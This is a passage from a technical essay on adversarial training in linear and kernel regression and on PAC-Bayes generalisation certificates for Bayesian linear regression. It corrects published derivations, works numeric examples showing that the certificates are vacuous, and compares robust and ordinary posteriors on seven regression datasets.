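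| 0.75 | 0.51θ* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.17θ* | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

At ε = 0.5, the robust gap of the adversarially trained model is about 50% wider than the standard gap of the ordinary one. The harsher loss causes all of this increase. When the loss is held fixed, adversarial training narrows the gap slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47 for the standard loss and from 0.90 to 0.76 for the adversarial loss. In VGG-19, by contrast, the change in weights alone widened the standard gap from about 10 points to 26.

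The robust gap rises and then falls, and it disappears at ε = 1.12, where the best weights reach zero. Whether it rises at all depends on the noise. For small ε, the formula becomes

(2σ²d/n) · (1 + √(2/π)·ε·(‖θ*‖/σ − σ/‖θ*‖))

so the robust gap widens with the radius if ‖θ*‖ is larger than σ and narrows if it is smaller. With very noisy labels, the reduction in overfitting outweighs the effect of the harsher loss.

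### More weights than examples

When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a certain radius, adversarial training yields the one with the smallest norm. Adversarial training thus fits the data exactly over a range of radii, whereas ridge regression and the lasso do so only in the limit as their penalty goes to zero.

One training example is enough to see why. If y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, the best weights have the form θ = cx, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − c| + ε|c|. For ε below 1, moving c towards 1 reduces the first term faster than it increases the second, so the minimum is at c = 1. For ε above 1, the minimum jumps to c = 0. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error also dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius.

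Below that radius, robust training with a Euclidean attacker can't change the standard gap, because it gives the same weights as ordinary minimum-norm fitting. The robust gap still grows with ε. All training residuals are zero, so for Gaussian data it equals τ² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖τ. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 features, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and noise variance 0.25, the fitted weights have a norm of about 0.87, the residual variance on new data is about 1, and the threshold radius is typically about 0.25. The standard gap is 1.00, and the robust gap is 1.14 at ε = 0.1 and 1.28 at ε = 0.2.

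A lower bound by More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, moves in the opposite direction. They consider any predictor whose output changes by at most L times the change in its input. If its average standard training loss is r, then

robust gap ≥ σ² − (√r + Lε)²

The attack can't raise the training loss above the squared bracket, and the expected test loss can't be below the noise variance. A predictor that fits its training data more closely than the noise level must therefore have a positive robust gap if Lε is small enough. In the example, L is ‖θ‖ and r is zero, so the bound falls from 0.24 at ε = 0.1 to 0.22 at ε = 0.2, while the true gap widens. The bound falls because it includes the attack's effect on the training loss but not on the test loss.

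Above the threshold radius, adversarial training no longer fits the data exactly, and the standard gap can change. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the exact standard test loss in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. With fewer examples than features, the loss fell as ε rose from small to moderate values, most steeply when n was close to d. An ordinary model that fits its training data exactly has a standard gap equal to its test loss. The adversarially trained model's gap can't exceed its test loss, which is lower, so adversarial training must narrow the standard gap in this range.

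Their curves have no flat stretch at small radii because the threshold radius, which depends on the largest of n roughly Gaussian numbers, slowly shrinks to zero as n grows.

With ten examples per feature, the standard test loss was nearly level at first and then rose with ε. We can't infer the change in the gap from this rise, because when data are plentiful, most of the extra test loss comes from trading accuracy for robustness, which raises the training loss too.

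Javanmard and colleagues also found double descent. With a fixed number of examples, the standard test loss peaks when there are about as many features as examples, then falls again. A larger training radius moves the peak to a larger number of features. Near the peak, a small change in radius or model size can therefore reverse a comparison between robust and ordinary training.

### Curved functions can be flat in the wrong places

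A linear predictor has the same slope everywhere, so reducing its slope at the training points also reduces it at new points. A curved function, however, can be flat at the training points and steep between them.

Kernel regression lets us study this without a neural network. It fits a linear predictor to a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from each input, so the resulting function f can be nonlinear in the original input. The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the predictor's weight vector in feature space.

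Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change the features directly. The loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², so training penalises the norm of f. Training this way also protects against attacks on the input that move the features by no more than ε. As in the linear case, a radius proportional to 1/√n works well without knowledge of the noise level.

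They tested the method on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, and measured R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. Ordinary kernel ridge regression had an R² of 0.57 on unchanged test inputs. When an attacker could change each input coordinate by 0.1, its R² fell to −0.16, which is worse than always predicting the average. Training with a feature radius of 0.01 raised R² under attack to 0.18 and lowered it only slightly on unchanged inputs, to 0.56. A radius of 0.1 gave 0.30 under attack and 0.38 on unchanged inputs.

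In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) let the attacker change the input instead, as in normal adversarial training. They study very small radii and add a ridge penalty λ‖f‖². If λ is much smaller than ε², training still fits every label almost exactly but also makes the function nearly flat at each training point, where the attacker would exploit any slope.

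Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and the training points are 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. A straight line with a slope of 1 fits them. The simplest curve that passes through both points and is flat at each is 3x² − 2x³, which has a slope of 1.5 halfway between them and differs from f everywhere except at 0, ½ and 1.

Zhang and Li prove that for two nearby training points, this kind of robust training gives a steeper function and a higher standard test error than ordinary kernel regression. Both methods fit the training labels, so robust training widens the standard generalisation gap. It also gives the function a much larger norm, which may be a simple version of what happens to the weights of deep networks. With a ridge penalty of order ε², robust training instead gives a lower test error and a smaller maximum slope than ordinary kernel regression.

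Stopping early can have the same effect as the penalty. In a simulation with 50 training points and no ridge penalty, the standard test error of adversarial training fell from 0.238 after ten steps to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. This resembles robust overfitting, except that in the networks Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, only the robust test error later rose.

A test on MNIST by Zhang and Li did not fully support the theory. They used random perturbations, for which they had proved similar results. Training with almost no ridge penalty should have done worse than ordinary regression, but it did better. Its test error for telling 2s from 7s was 0.16, against 0.21 for ordinary regression. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems. The theory is for vanishingly small perturbations, so it also may not describe the ones they used.

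## Bayesian linear regression: deriving a certificate from loss moments

We can calculate a linear predictor's generalisation gaps directly if we know the data distribution, but we must compute a certificate from only a training set and a few stated constants. Sabanayagam and colleagues derived such certificates for Bayesian linear regression, which produces a probability distribution over weights rather than a single best set. PAC-Bayes theory suits this method because it bounds the average loss over weights drawn from a distribution.

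Each of their certificates has one part that comes from the training data and another, from the moments of the loss, that limits how misleading that data can be. Several formulas below differ from the published ones because they correct algebra mistakes that affect the results.

### The model and its variances

The label is θ*ᵀx plus Gaussian noise, and the prior for each of the d weights is a Gaussian centred on zero. Three variances appear throughout:

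| Symbol | Variance of |
|---|---|
| σ² | the noise in the labels |
| σ_x² | each coordinate of the input |
| σ_p² | each weight under the prior |

The paper describes σ_x² as the expected squared length of the whole input, but uses it as the variance of one coordinate in the derivation and simulations.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood. If we write u = y − θᵀx for the residual and leave out a constant that doesn't depend on the weights,

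standard loss = u²/(2σ²)

adversarial loss = (|u| + ε‖θ‖)²/(2σ²)

These are the squared losses from least-squares regression divided by 2σ². The true weights θ* have an expected standard loss of ½.

### Why an unbounded loss needs extra assumptions

Suppose a model's loss is ten million on one example in a million and zero on the rest. Its expected loss is 10, but its average loss on a training set of 1,000 examples will almost always be zero. Catoni's certificate rules out such cases by assuming that the loss is bounded. Squared error is unbounded, so a certificate for it needs a different assumption.

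The usual assumption concerns the cumulant generating function (CGF). A certificate fails when the training loss is too low, so the quantity to control is R − ℓ, the amount by which the loss on one example falls short of its expected value:

ψ(t) = ln E[ exp( t(R − ℓ) ) ]

For small t, the CGF is close to t²/2 times the variance of the loss. Higher moments matter more as t grows, because the exponential gives more weight to large deviations.

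If ℓ = u²/2, where u is a standard Gaussian, the expected loss is ½. The CGF for deviations below the expected loss is t/2 − ½ln(1 + t), which is 0.047 at t = 0.5. For deviations above it, the CGF is −t/2 − ½ln(1 − t), which is 0.097 at t = 0.5 and infinite at t = 1 because the loss is unbounded.

A random quantity is sub-gamma with variance factor s² and scale c if its CGF satisfies

ψ(t) ≤ s²t² / (2(1 − ct)) for all t between 0 and 1/c

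Near t = 0, this bound is close to the CGF of a Gaussian with variance s². It rises to infinity as t approaches 1/c, so it allows heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the example, the upward deviations are sub-gamma with s² = ½ and c = 1, which gives a bound of 0.125 at t = 0.5. The downward deviations satisfy the stricter bound t²/4 for every t, because a squared loss can't fall below zero.

So squared loss causes little trouble for one fixed predictor. The trouble comes from having to cover every possible predictor. With Gaussian data, a predictor with expected loss R has the CGF

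ψ_θ(t) = tR − ½ln(1 + 2tR)

At t = 1 this is 0.15 for R = ½ and 47.7 for R = 50, and it grows without limit as the weights grow.

### The general theorem and the earlier regression certificate

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, proved the theorem on which Sabanayagam and colleagues build. Suppose that some function ψ(t) is an upper limit on ψ_θ(t) for every θ, and fix t before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every distribution ρ over the weights satisfies

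E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β) ) / (nt) + ψ(t)/t

For a sub-gamma loss, the last term is at most s²t/(2(1 − ct)). A small t keeps this term low but gives more weight to the divergence from the prior.

Choosing the t that gives the lowest bound after seeing the data requires a correction to the bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that two earlier papers omitted this correction, which invalidates their proofs. For a choice among K values of t, the correction is the usual change from ln(1/β) to ln(K/β). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove a bound with no free parameter for losses whose CGF has a common limit.

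An earlier certificate for regression had fixed t at 1. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, stated that a sub-gamma loss with c < 1 satisfies

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β) ) / n + s²/(2(1 − c))

They chose t = 1 because setting ρ to the ordinary Bayesian posterior then minimises the right-hand side. The disadvantage is that the last term doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues also use t = 1.

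Neither paper meets the condition in Banerjee and Montúfar's theorem, which requires a bound on the CGF for every θ. No finite bound exists for squared loss with unrestricted weights. Both instead bound an average over predictors drawn from the prior, which needs more care.

### Averaging over the prior

A 2016 theorem by Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, which Germain and colleagues also use, does allow an average over the prior. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, and with probability at least 1 − β, every ρ satisfies

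E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β) + Ψ(λ) ) / λ

where Ψ(λ) = ln E_π E_S[ exp( λ(R − r) ) ] and E_S averages over training sets.

We first replace an average over ρ with an average over the prior, using the inequality E_ρ[φ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(φ)], which holds for any function φ of the weights. We then set φ = λ(R − r) and apply Markov's inequality, which shows that the random number E_π[exp(φ)] exceeds its mean divided by β with probability at most β.

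All n examples share one draw of θ from the prior π. They are independent given θ, so their CGFs add up, and setting λ = n gives Ψ(n) = ln E_π[exp(nψ_θ(1))]. Germain and colleagues instead calculate n × ln E_π[exp(ψ_θ(1))], as though each example had its own draw. Suppose that half the predictors in the prior have a CGF of 0 and half have a CGF of 1, with n = 10. The correct moment term, Ψ(n)/n, is 0.93, but using separate draws gives 0.62. By Jensen's inequality, the value with separate draws is never larger than the correct one, so the certificate is too low.

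### The moment bound for the standard loss

To bound Ψ(λ) correctly, we can follow the same steps as the two papers but keep λ in place of 1.

1. Since losses can't be negative, exp(−λr) is at most 1, and Ψ(λ) ≤ ln E_π[exp(λR)]. This step loses the most precision. What remains is at least λ times the prior's average expected loss, so the finished certificate can never be lower than the average loss of weights drawn from the prior without any training.

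2. The expected loss is R = (σ_x²‖θ − θ*‖² + σ²)/(2σ²). This is exact when the input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero.

3. The average over the Gaussian prior is also exact. With c = σ_p²σ_x²/σ² and the signal-to-noise ratio A = σ_x²‖θ*‖²/σ², it gives

   ln E_π[exp(λR)] = −(d/2)·ln(1 − λc) + λA/(2(1 − λc)) + λ/2

   This is finite only if λc is below 1.

4. The inequality −ln(1 − x) ≤ x/(1 − x) removes the logarithm. It loses little when x is small, but at x = 0.5 it replaces 0.69 with 1.

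The result has the sub-gamma form λ²s²/(2(1 − cλ)), with

c = σ_p²σ_x²/σ²

s² = (1/λ)·(cd + A + 1 − cλ)

A sub-gamma variance factor must be a single constant that works for every λ, but this one grows without limit as λ approaches zero because the first step discards the part of the loss that would have cancelled most of R. The bound for any single λ is still valid.

Setting λ = n gives the moment term for the standard loss:

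m = ½ + (cd + A) / (2(1 − nc)), provided that nc < 1

The published version has 1 − c in place of 1 − nc. This difference is serious because nc is the ratio of the information the data provide about each weight to the information the prior provides. The prior has a precision (inverse variance) of 1/σ_p², and n examples add about nσ_x²/σ². The corrected certificate therefore applies only while the data provide less information than the prior.

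### The condition is not just a technicality

The published version fails when nc is above 1. Suppose there are more weights than examples, so some direction is perpendicular to every training input. Let ρ be the prior with its centre moved a distance a in that direction. The average training loss stays the same, and the KL divergence is a²/(2σ_p²). For large a, the expected loss rises by about a²σ_x²/(2σ²), which is c times the KL divergence. The certificate adds only 1/n of the KL divergence, so if c is larger than 1/n, the certificate fails for every training set once a is large enough.

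Nobody would choose that ρ as a model. The certificates for actual posteriors may well hold most of the time, since the moment term already exceeds the prior's average loss and training usually improves on the prior. But the proof applies to those posteriors only through a claim about all distributions, so it doesn't establish their certificates.

Germain and colleagues' synthetic experiment uses 20 weights, a prior variance of 0.01 and an assumed noise variance of 2, so c = 0.005. They plotted their certificate for up to a million examples, but the corrected condition allows at most 199. Their moment term is 0.14 for every n, whereas the corrected term is 0.25 at n = 100 and about 22.5 at n = 199.

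Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, restated the certificate with λ < 1/c. They presented this as stating the earlier theorem more explicitly rather than correcting it, but setting λ = n in their version requires nc < 1.

They also improved the first step of the derivation. For Gaussian inputs, one can keep exp(−λr) and average it exactly, which gives

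Ψ(λ) = ln E_π[ exp(λR) / (1 + 2λR/n)^(n/2) ]

For a fixed λ below 1/c, this goes to zero as n grows, but the divergence term is then (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β))/λ, which doesn't shrink with more data.

Shalaeva and colleagues suggest letting λ grow with n to make the whole certificate converge, but this fails if the Gaussian prior stays fixed. Once λ exceeds 1/c, the exponential in the numerator outgrows the power of R in the denominator, and the average over the prior is infinite. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025), which extends the certificate to several outputs, describes their convergence analysis as informal.

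Another way out is to bound something other than the average expected loss. Banerjee and Montúfar derive their theorem from an inequality by Tong Zhang that holds for any loss, bounded or not. For Gaussian data and t = 1, it gives

½·E_ρ[ ln(1 + 2R) ] ≤ E_ρ[r] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β) ) / n

This bound holds for every n and every prior variance, and it has no moment term. If the right-hand side is 0.6, the geometric average of 1 + 2R is at most 3.3, which corresponds to an expected loss of about 1.2. But the logarithm grows slowly, so a small part of ρ could have a very high expected loss without violating the bound.

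### The moment bound for the adversarial loss

The adversarial loss contains a cross term, 2ε̂‖θ‖·|u|, which makes the average over the prior awkward. Sabanayagam and colleagues remove it with the inequality

(|u| + ε̂‖θ‖)² ≤ 2u² + 2ε̂²‖θ‖²

The two sides are equal only when the attack moves the prediction by the size of the residual. If |u| = 1 and ε̂‖θ‖ = 0.1, the left side is 1.21 and the right side is 2.02.

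After this step, the expected adversarial loss is at most (σ_x²‖θ − θ*‖² + σ² + ε̂²‖θ‖²)/σ², which is again quadratic in θ. The Gaussian average over the prior gives

−(d/2)·ln(1 − λĉ) + λA(1 − 2λσ_p²ε̂²/σ²)/(1 − λĉ) + λ

where ĉ is the scale for the adversarial loss. The derivation then loses a little more precision by replacing the bracket after A with 1, and it removes the logarithm in the same way as before. The result is

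ĉ = 2σ_p²(σ_x² + ε̂²)/σ²

ŝ² = (2/λ)·(ĉd/2 + A + 1 − ĉλ)

The published variance factor has ĉd instead of ĉd/2. That is still a valid upper limit, but a looser one than the proof supports.

With λ = n, the moment term for the adversarial loss is

m̂ = 1 + (ĉd/2 + A) / (1 − nĉ), provided that nĉ < 1

A stronger attack raises ĉ, which increases the numerator, reduces the denominator and tightens the condition on n. Computing either m or m̂ also requires knowing σ², σ_x² and ‖θ*‖, or at least upper bounds on the terms that depend on them.

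### The robust posterior

Bayes' rule has an equivalent form as an optimisation problem. Write L(θ) for the total loss on the training set, which is n times the average r. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution ρ that minimises

E_ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π)

The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps ρ close to the prior. The solution is

ρ(θ) = π(θ)·exp(−L(θ)) / z, with z = E_π[exp(−L)]

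The normalising constant z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Generalised Bayesian inference uses the same formula for losses that don't come from a probability model. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace L with the total adversarial loss L_ε and call the result the robust posterior.

Suppose there are only two candidate weights, with equal prior probability. The first has a total standard loss of 1 and a total adversarial loss of 4. The second has a standard loss of 2 and an adversarial loss of 3. The ordinary posterior gives the first weight a probability of 73%, and the robust posterior gives the second weight a probability of 73%.

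With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the ordinary posterior is Gaussian, but the robust posterior isn't, because L_ε contains |u| and ‖θ‖. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore sample from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the loss to explore the distribution.

Other definitions are also reasonable. The function exp(−ℓ_ε) isn't a true likelihood, because its integral over all possible labels depends on the weights. For instance, when ε‖θ‖ equals the noise standard deviation, the integral is 32% of what it would be without an attack. Dividing by this integral would give a proper likelihood, but it would also partly undo the attack's penalty on larger weights. The paper discusses several alternatives of this kind and chooses the unnormalised version because it keeps the loss simple enough to analyse.

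The definition also extends beyond Gaussian noise, but the certificates cover only the Gaussian case. For a linear predictor with an exponential-family likelihood, as in logistic or Poisson regression, the worst attack still moves the input by ε in the direction of θ or −θ, so the adversarial loss is the larger of the two resulting losses.

### From average loss to normalising constant

With λ = n, the certificate contains E_ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/n. For the ordinary posterior, ln(ρ/π) = −L − ln z, so

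E_ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[L − L − ln z] = −ln z

The same calculation works for the robust posterior with L_ε and its own constant z_ε. In the two-weight example, the average adversarial loss is 3.27 and the divergence is 0.11. They add up to 3.38, which is −ln z_ε.

For ordinary Bayesian regression, z is the marginal likelihood (apart from the constant left out of the loss), the standard Bayesian measure of how well a model explains the data. Germain and colleagues use this to connect Bayesian model selection with generalisation certificates, since the model with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest certificate when the moment terms are equal. In their demonstration with 15 noisy points from a sine curve, the training loss fell sharply between the quadratic and cubic polynomials and only slightly after that. The KL divergence kept rising with the degree, so the cubic had the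 lowest total. In the adversarial case, z_ε isn't a marginal likelihood, because exp(−L_ε) isn't a probability of the data.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and Y the vector of labels. For the ordinary posterior, a Gaussian integral gives B = −ln z exactly:

B = ½·ln det( I + (σ_p²/σ²)XᵀX ) + min over θ of { ‖Y − Xθ‖²/(2σ²) + ‖θ‖²/(2σ_p²) }

The minimum is the lowest value of the ridge regression objective, and it is higher when the model fits the data poorly or requires large weights. The log-determinant is a penalty that increases as the data determine the weights more precisely. With one weight, it is ½·ln(1 + σ_p²Σxᵢ²/σ²), so it grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

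### Checking the factor k

No such exact formula exists for the robust posterior. Sabanayagam and colleagues apply their inequality for the adversarial loss again, which gives an upper limit B_ε on −ln z_ε. With k = 1 + 2nε²σ_p²/σ², the correct result is

B_ε = ½·ln det( kI + (2σ_p²/σ²)XᵀX ) + (k/σ²)·YᵀU⁻¹Y

where U = kI + (2σ_p²/σ²)XXᵀ. The February 2025 text has 1/k in place of k in the second term. The mistake comes from taking a factor out of an inverse matrix. The proof reaches the inverse of I + (2σ_p²/(kσ²))XXᵀ, which is U/k, and the inverse of U/k is k times U⁻¹.

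The second term also has a direct meaning, which provides an independent check. It is the minimum over θ of

‖Y − Xθ‖²/σ² + ( nε²/σ² + 1/(2σ_p²) )·‖θ‖²

This is again a ridge regression objective, with a penalty that grows with ε². With one training example, one weight, and x, y, σ, σ_p and ε all equal to 1, the expression becomes (1 − θ)² + 1.5θ², whose minimum is 3/5. The formula with k also gives 3/5, but the printed formula gives 1/15.

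In the same example, direct integration gives −ln z_ε = 1.14. The corrected upper bound, 1.40, is above this value, but the printed formula gives 0.87, which is too low to be an upper bound.

### The four certificates

With the corrections, the certificates are as follows. Each one also includes ln(1/β)/n.

| Posterior | Standard loss on new data | Adversarial loss on new data, radius ε̂ |
|---|---|---|
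| Ordinary | B/n + m | 2B/n + dε̂²σ_p²/(σ² − 2nε̂²σ_p²) + m̂ |
| Robust, trained at radius ε | B_ε/n + m | B_ε/n + m̂ if ε̂ ≤ ε |

The terms with B or B_ε come from the training data. The terms m and m̂ account for the risk that the training loss is misleading, and ln(1/β)/n is added for the chosen confidence level. The entries with m require nc < 1, and those with m̂ require nĉ < 1.

For the ordinary posterior under attack, the training part must account for a loss that the posterior didn't minimise. The difference L_ε̂ − L is at most L + nε̂²‖θ‖²/σ². Sabanayagam and colleagues bound its average with Jensen's inequality, E_ρ[g] ≤ ln E_ρ[exp(g)]. The factor exp(L) then cancels exp(−L) in the posterior, leaving an average over the prior. This produces the second B and the term with ε̂². They say this extra term grows linearly when ε̂ is small, but it grows with the square of ε̂.

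Jensen's inequality simplifies the formula but loosens the bound. An analyst can instead draw weights from the ordinary posterior, attack the training inputs and estimate the average adversarial loss directly. Adding KL/n to this estimate gives a tighter value for the same part of the certificate, apart from a small sampling error.

For the robust posterior on unchanged inputs, the table gives a simpler certificate than the paper. The standard loss is never larger than the adversarial loss, so −ln z_ε bounds the total standard loss plus the divergence. The published certificate uses Jensen's inequality here too, to get 2B_ε minus a similar expression. That expression is missing a factor of ½ on one term. With the factor restored, the expression is never larger than B_ε, so the published certificate can't be lower than the simpler one.

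The same reasoning covers any test radius up to the training radius, because a weaker attack can't produce a larger loss. The paper proves the certificate with B_ε/n for equal radii only. For different radii it gives

2B_ε/n + d(ε̂² − ε²)σ_p² / (σ² − 2n(ε̂² − ε²)σ_p²) + m̂ + ln(1/β)/n

When ε̂ equals ε, the second term is zero, but the training part is still twice as large as in the certificate for equal radii. So the formula is useful only when the test attack is stronger than the training attack.

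Even then, another argument gives a better bound when the test radius ε̂ is only modestly larger than the training radius ε. Whenever ε̂ > ε, |u| + ε̂‖θ‖ ≤ (ε̂/ε)(|u| + ε‖θ‖). The adversarial loss at ε̂ is therefore at most (ε̂/ε)² times the loss at ε, and the training part of the certificate is at most (ε̂/ε)²·B_ε/n. If ε̂ is 10% larger than ε, this increases the training part by 21% instead of doubling it. This bound remains better at least until ε̂ reaches √2·ε.

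### How the radius and the weights enter

Certificates for neural networks multiply the perturbation radius by the size of the trained weights. Here the moment term contains a similar product, since

ĉd/2 = dσ_p²·(σ_x² + ε̂²)/σ²

and dσ_p² is the expected squared length of a weight vector drawn from the prior. The analyst fixes this length before seeing the data, so the moment term is the same whether training produces large weights or small ones. The trained weights affect the certificate only through B and B_ε.

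The exact quantity −ln z_ε must rise with the training radius, because a stronger attack increases the loss for every nonzero θ. But this quantity includes the average training loss, so its rise doesn't show that the gap widens. The KL divergence, which is closer to a measure of overfitting, can rise or fall. A stronger attack reduces the divergence by pulling the weights towards zero, the centre of the prior, but also increases it by concentrating the posterior.

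Part of the difference between the two columns of the table has nothing to do with the attack. At ε̂ = 0 the standard and adversarial losses are identical, yet m̂ is at least twice m. The doubling comes from the inequality that removed the cross term, which replaces u² with 2u² even when the attacker can't change anything. A weighted version of the inequality avoids this:

(|u| + ε̂‖θ‖)² ≤ (1 + ε̂/σ_x)·u² + ε̂(ε̂ + σ_x)·‖θ‖²

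At ε̂ = 0, both sides equal u², and the moment terms for the two losses agree. For small radii, the right side grows linearly with ε̂, as does the adversarial loss.

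## The same certificate in numbers: what it shows and what it cannot

Sabanayagam and colleagues checked their certificates on synthetic data with five features, noise variance σ² = 1/9, prior variance σ_p² = 0.01 and true weights with ‖θ*‖² = 0.5. With these values we can calculate the size of each part of a certificate and how much of it comes from the attack. The paper doesn't give the input variance σ_x², so we use 1 here.

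### The moment term

For the standard loss, the scale is c = 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and the signal-to-noise ratio is A = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The variance factor is then s² = cd − c + 1 + A = 5.86, and the published moment term s²/(2(1 − c)) is 3.22. The same calculation for the adversarial loss, at several test radii ε̂, gives:

| Loss on new data | Published moment term | With the weighted inequality | Most examples the corrected certificate allows | Expected loss of θ* |
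|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.22 | 3.22 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, ε̂ = 0 | 7.59 | 3.22 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, ε̂ = 0.5 | 8.26 | 5.33 | 4 | 1.91 |
| Adversarial, ε̂ = 1 | 10.84 | 8.17 | 2 | 4.44 |
| Adversarial, ε̂ = 2 | 91.0 | 28.5 | 1 | 12.9 |

Even with no attack (ε̂ = 0), the published adversarial term is 7.59, more than double the standard term of 3.22. At ε̂ = 0.1, the radius in the paper's experiments on real data, it is 7.61. The attack therefore accounts for less than 1% of the difference between the standard and adversarial terms at that radius. The rest comes from the inequality that replaces u² with 2u². The weighted inequality, which is exact at ε̂ = 0, gives 3.6 at ε̂ = 0.1.

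No certificate exists beyond ε̂ = 2.13, where the adversarial scale ĉ reaches 1. The certificate fails because it averages an exponential of the loss over the prior, and a few draws with enormous weights make that average infinite. At ε̂ = 2.13 the loss itself behaves normally, and the true weights have an expected loss of about 14.

The published formula uses 1 − c where the proof requires 1 − nc, so in effect it gives the moment term for a single training example. The corrected term for the standard loss is 5.0 with five examples, 25 with ten and 248 with eleven. With twelve, there is no certificate. A smaller input variance would allow more examples. If the expected squared length of the whole input were 1, rather than that of each coordinate, the limit for the standard loss would be 55 examples instead of 11.

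The moment term also grows linearly with ‖θ*‖². At ‖θ*‖² = 0, 0.5 and 2, the published standard term is 0.75, 3.22 and 10.6, and the adversarial term at ε̂ = 0.1 is 2.1, 7.6 and 24. A larger radius makes this growth steeper, because the adversarial term contains A/(1 − ĉ). Adding 1 to ‖θ*‖² raises the adversarial term by 11 at ε̂ = 0.1 and by 90 at ε̂ = 2.

### Predicting zero gives a better guarantee

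A model that always predicts zero has an expected loss of ½ + A/2, or 2.75 here. No attack can raise this, because the model ignores its input.

The published moment term for the standard loss equals ½ + (cd + A)/(2(1 − c)), which for any choice of settings is larger than ½ + A/2, the loss of predicting zero. The adversarial term is always larger than 1 + A, which is twice that loss. The corrected terms are at least as large as these limits, and the other parts of the certificate can't be negative. So anyone who knows the constants needed to compute one of these certificates can get a lower guarantee by predicting zero, without any training. By the definition used so far, the certificates are vacuous at every radius and sample size.

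The cause is the step in the proof that discards the training loss. That step keeps the certificate above the average loss of weights drawn from the prior, which is 2.98 here, however much data there is. With 10,000 examples, the published certificate is 3.72, of which about 0.50 depends on the data. The ordinary posterior's expected loss is also about 0.50, and its standard generalisation gap is about d/n = 0.0005. The moment term is therefore more than 6,000 times the gap.

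Germain and colleagues calculated a moment term of only 0.14, partly because they assumed a noise variance of 2 when the true one was 1/9, and so divided every squared error by 4 rather than by 2/9. Their certificate is also uninformative, despite the small number, because predicting zero has a loss of 0.09 on the same scale.

### Which radius, and whose weights

The moment term depends on the test radius but not on the training radius or the trained weights, so its rise from 7.6 to 91 provides no evidence about adversarial training.

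The training radius ε enters through B_ε, the bound on the training loss plus the KL divergence. With unlimited data, B_ε/n approaches

1 + Aε²/(1 + ε²)

which is 1.04 at ε = 0.1, 1.9 at ε = 0.5 and 3.25 at ε = 1. Every generalisation gap is zero in this limit. The certificate still rises with the training radius, because a stronger attack makes the training examples harder to fit.

For the ordinary posterior under attack, the published certificate has another term, dε̂²σ_p²/(σ² − 2nε̂²σ_p²). At ε̂ = 0.1 this term is 0.005 with 100 examples, 0.45 with 550 and 4.5 with 555. With 556 examples the denominator becomes negative. The integral behind the formula is then infinite, so there is no certificate, but the formula still returns −5.6, which lowers the apparent bound. With 1,000 examples the reduction is only 0.006, which is easy to overlook. The paper doesn't state that the denominator must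 be positive, and its synthetic experiments use up to 10,000 examples. This condition matters only for the published version, since the corrected requirement nĉ < 1 is always stricter.

### Results on seven real datasets

Sabanayagam and colleagues also compared the two posteriors on seven public regression datasets, with between 393 and 20,640 examples and between five and eleven features. They used 70% of each dataset for training, repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and set both the training and the test radius to 0.1. These are the adversarial test losses for two of the three prior variances they tried:

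| Dataset | Ordinary, σ_p² = 1/d | Robust, σ_p² = 1/d | Ordinary, σ_p² = 1/100 | Robust, σ_p² = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.2539 | 1.2178 | 1.2221 | 1.2172 |
| Air Foil | 1.2194 | 1.2175 | 1.2183 | 1.2219 |
| Air Quality | 0.9826 | 0.9792 | 0.9800 | 0.9791 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0552 | 1.0469 | 1.0471 | 1.0474 |
| California Housing | 1.1910 | 1.1769 | 1.1862 | 1.1768 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.9996 | 0.9945 | 1.0007 | 1.0006 |
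| Wine Quality | 1.2696 | 1.2627 | 1.2642 | 1.2614 |

With σ_p² = 1/d, the robust posterior does better under attack on all seven datasets. The differences look small partly because the loss includes the constant ½ ln(2πσ²), which is 0.92 if the noise variance is 1, as the size of the losses suggests. Without the constant, the robust posterior lowers the loss on Abalone from 0.335 to 0.299, or by 11%. On Air Foil the improvement is only 0.002, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.008 across seeds.

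The paper describes the robust posterior as consistently more robust, but with the tighter prior variance of 1/100, the ordinary posterior does slightly better on Air Foil and Auto MPG. On Abalone, the tighter prior lowers the ordinary posterior's adversarial loss from 1.2539 to 1.2221, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from switching to the robust posterior. This makes sense because adversarial training and a tighter prior both shrink the weights in linear regression. On California Housing, however, the tighter prior gives only about a third of the improvement from switching to the robust posterior.

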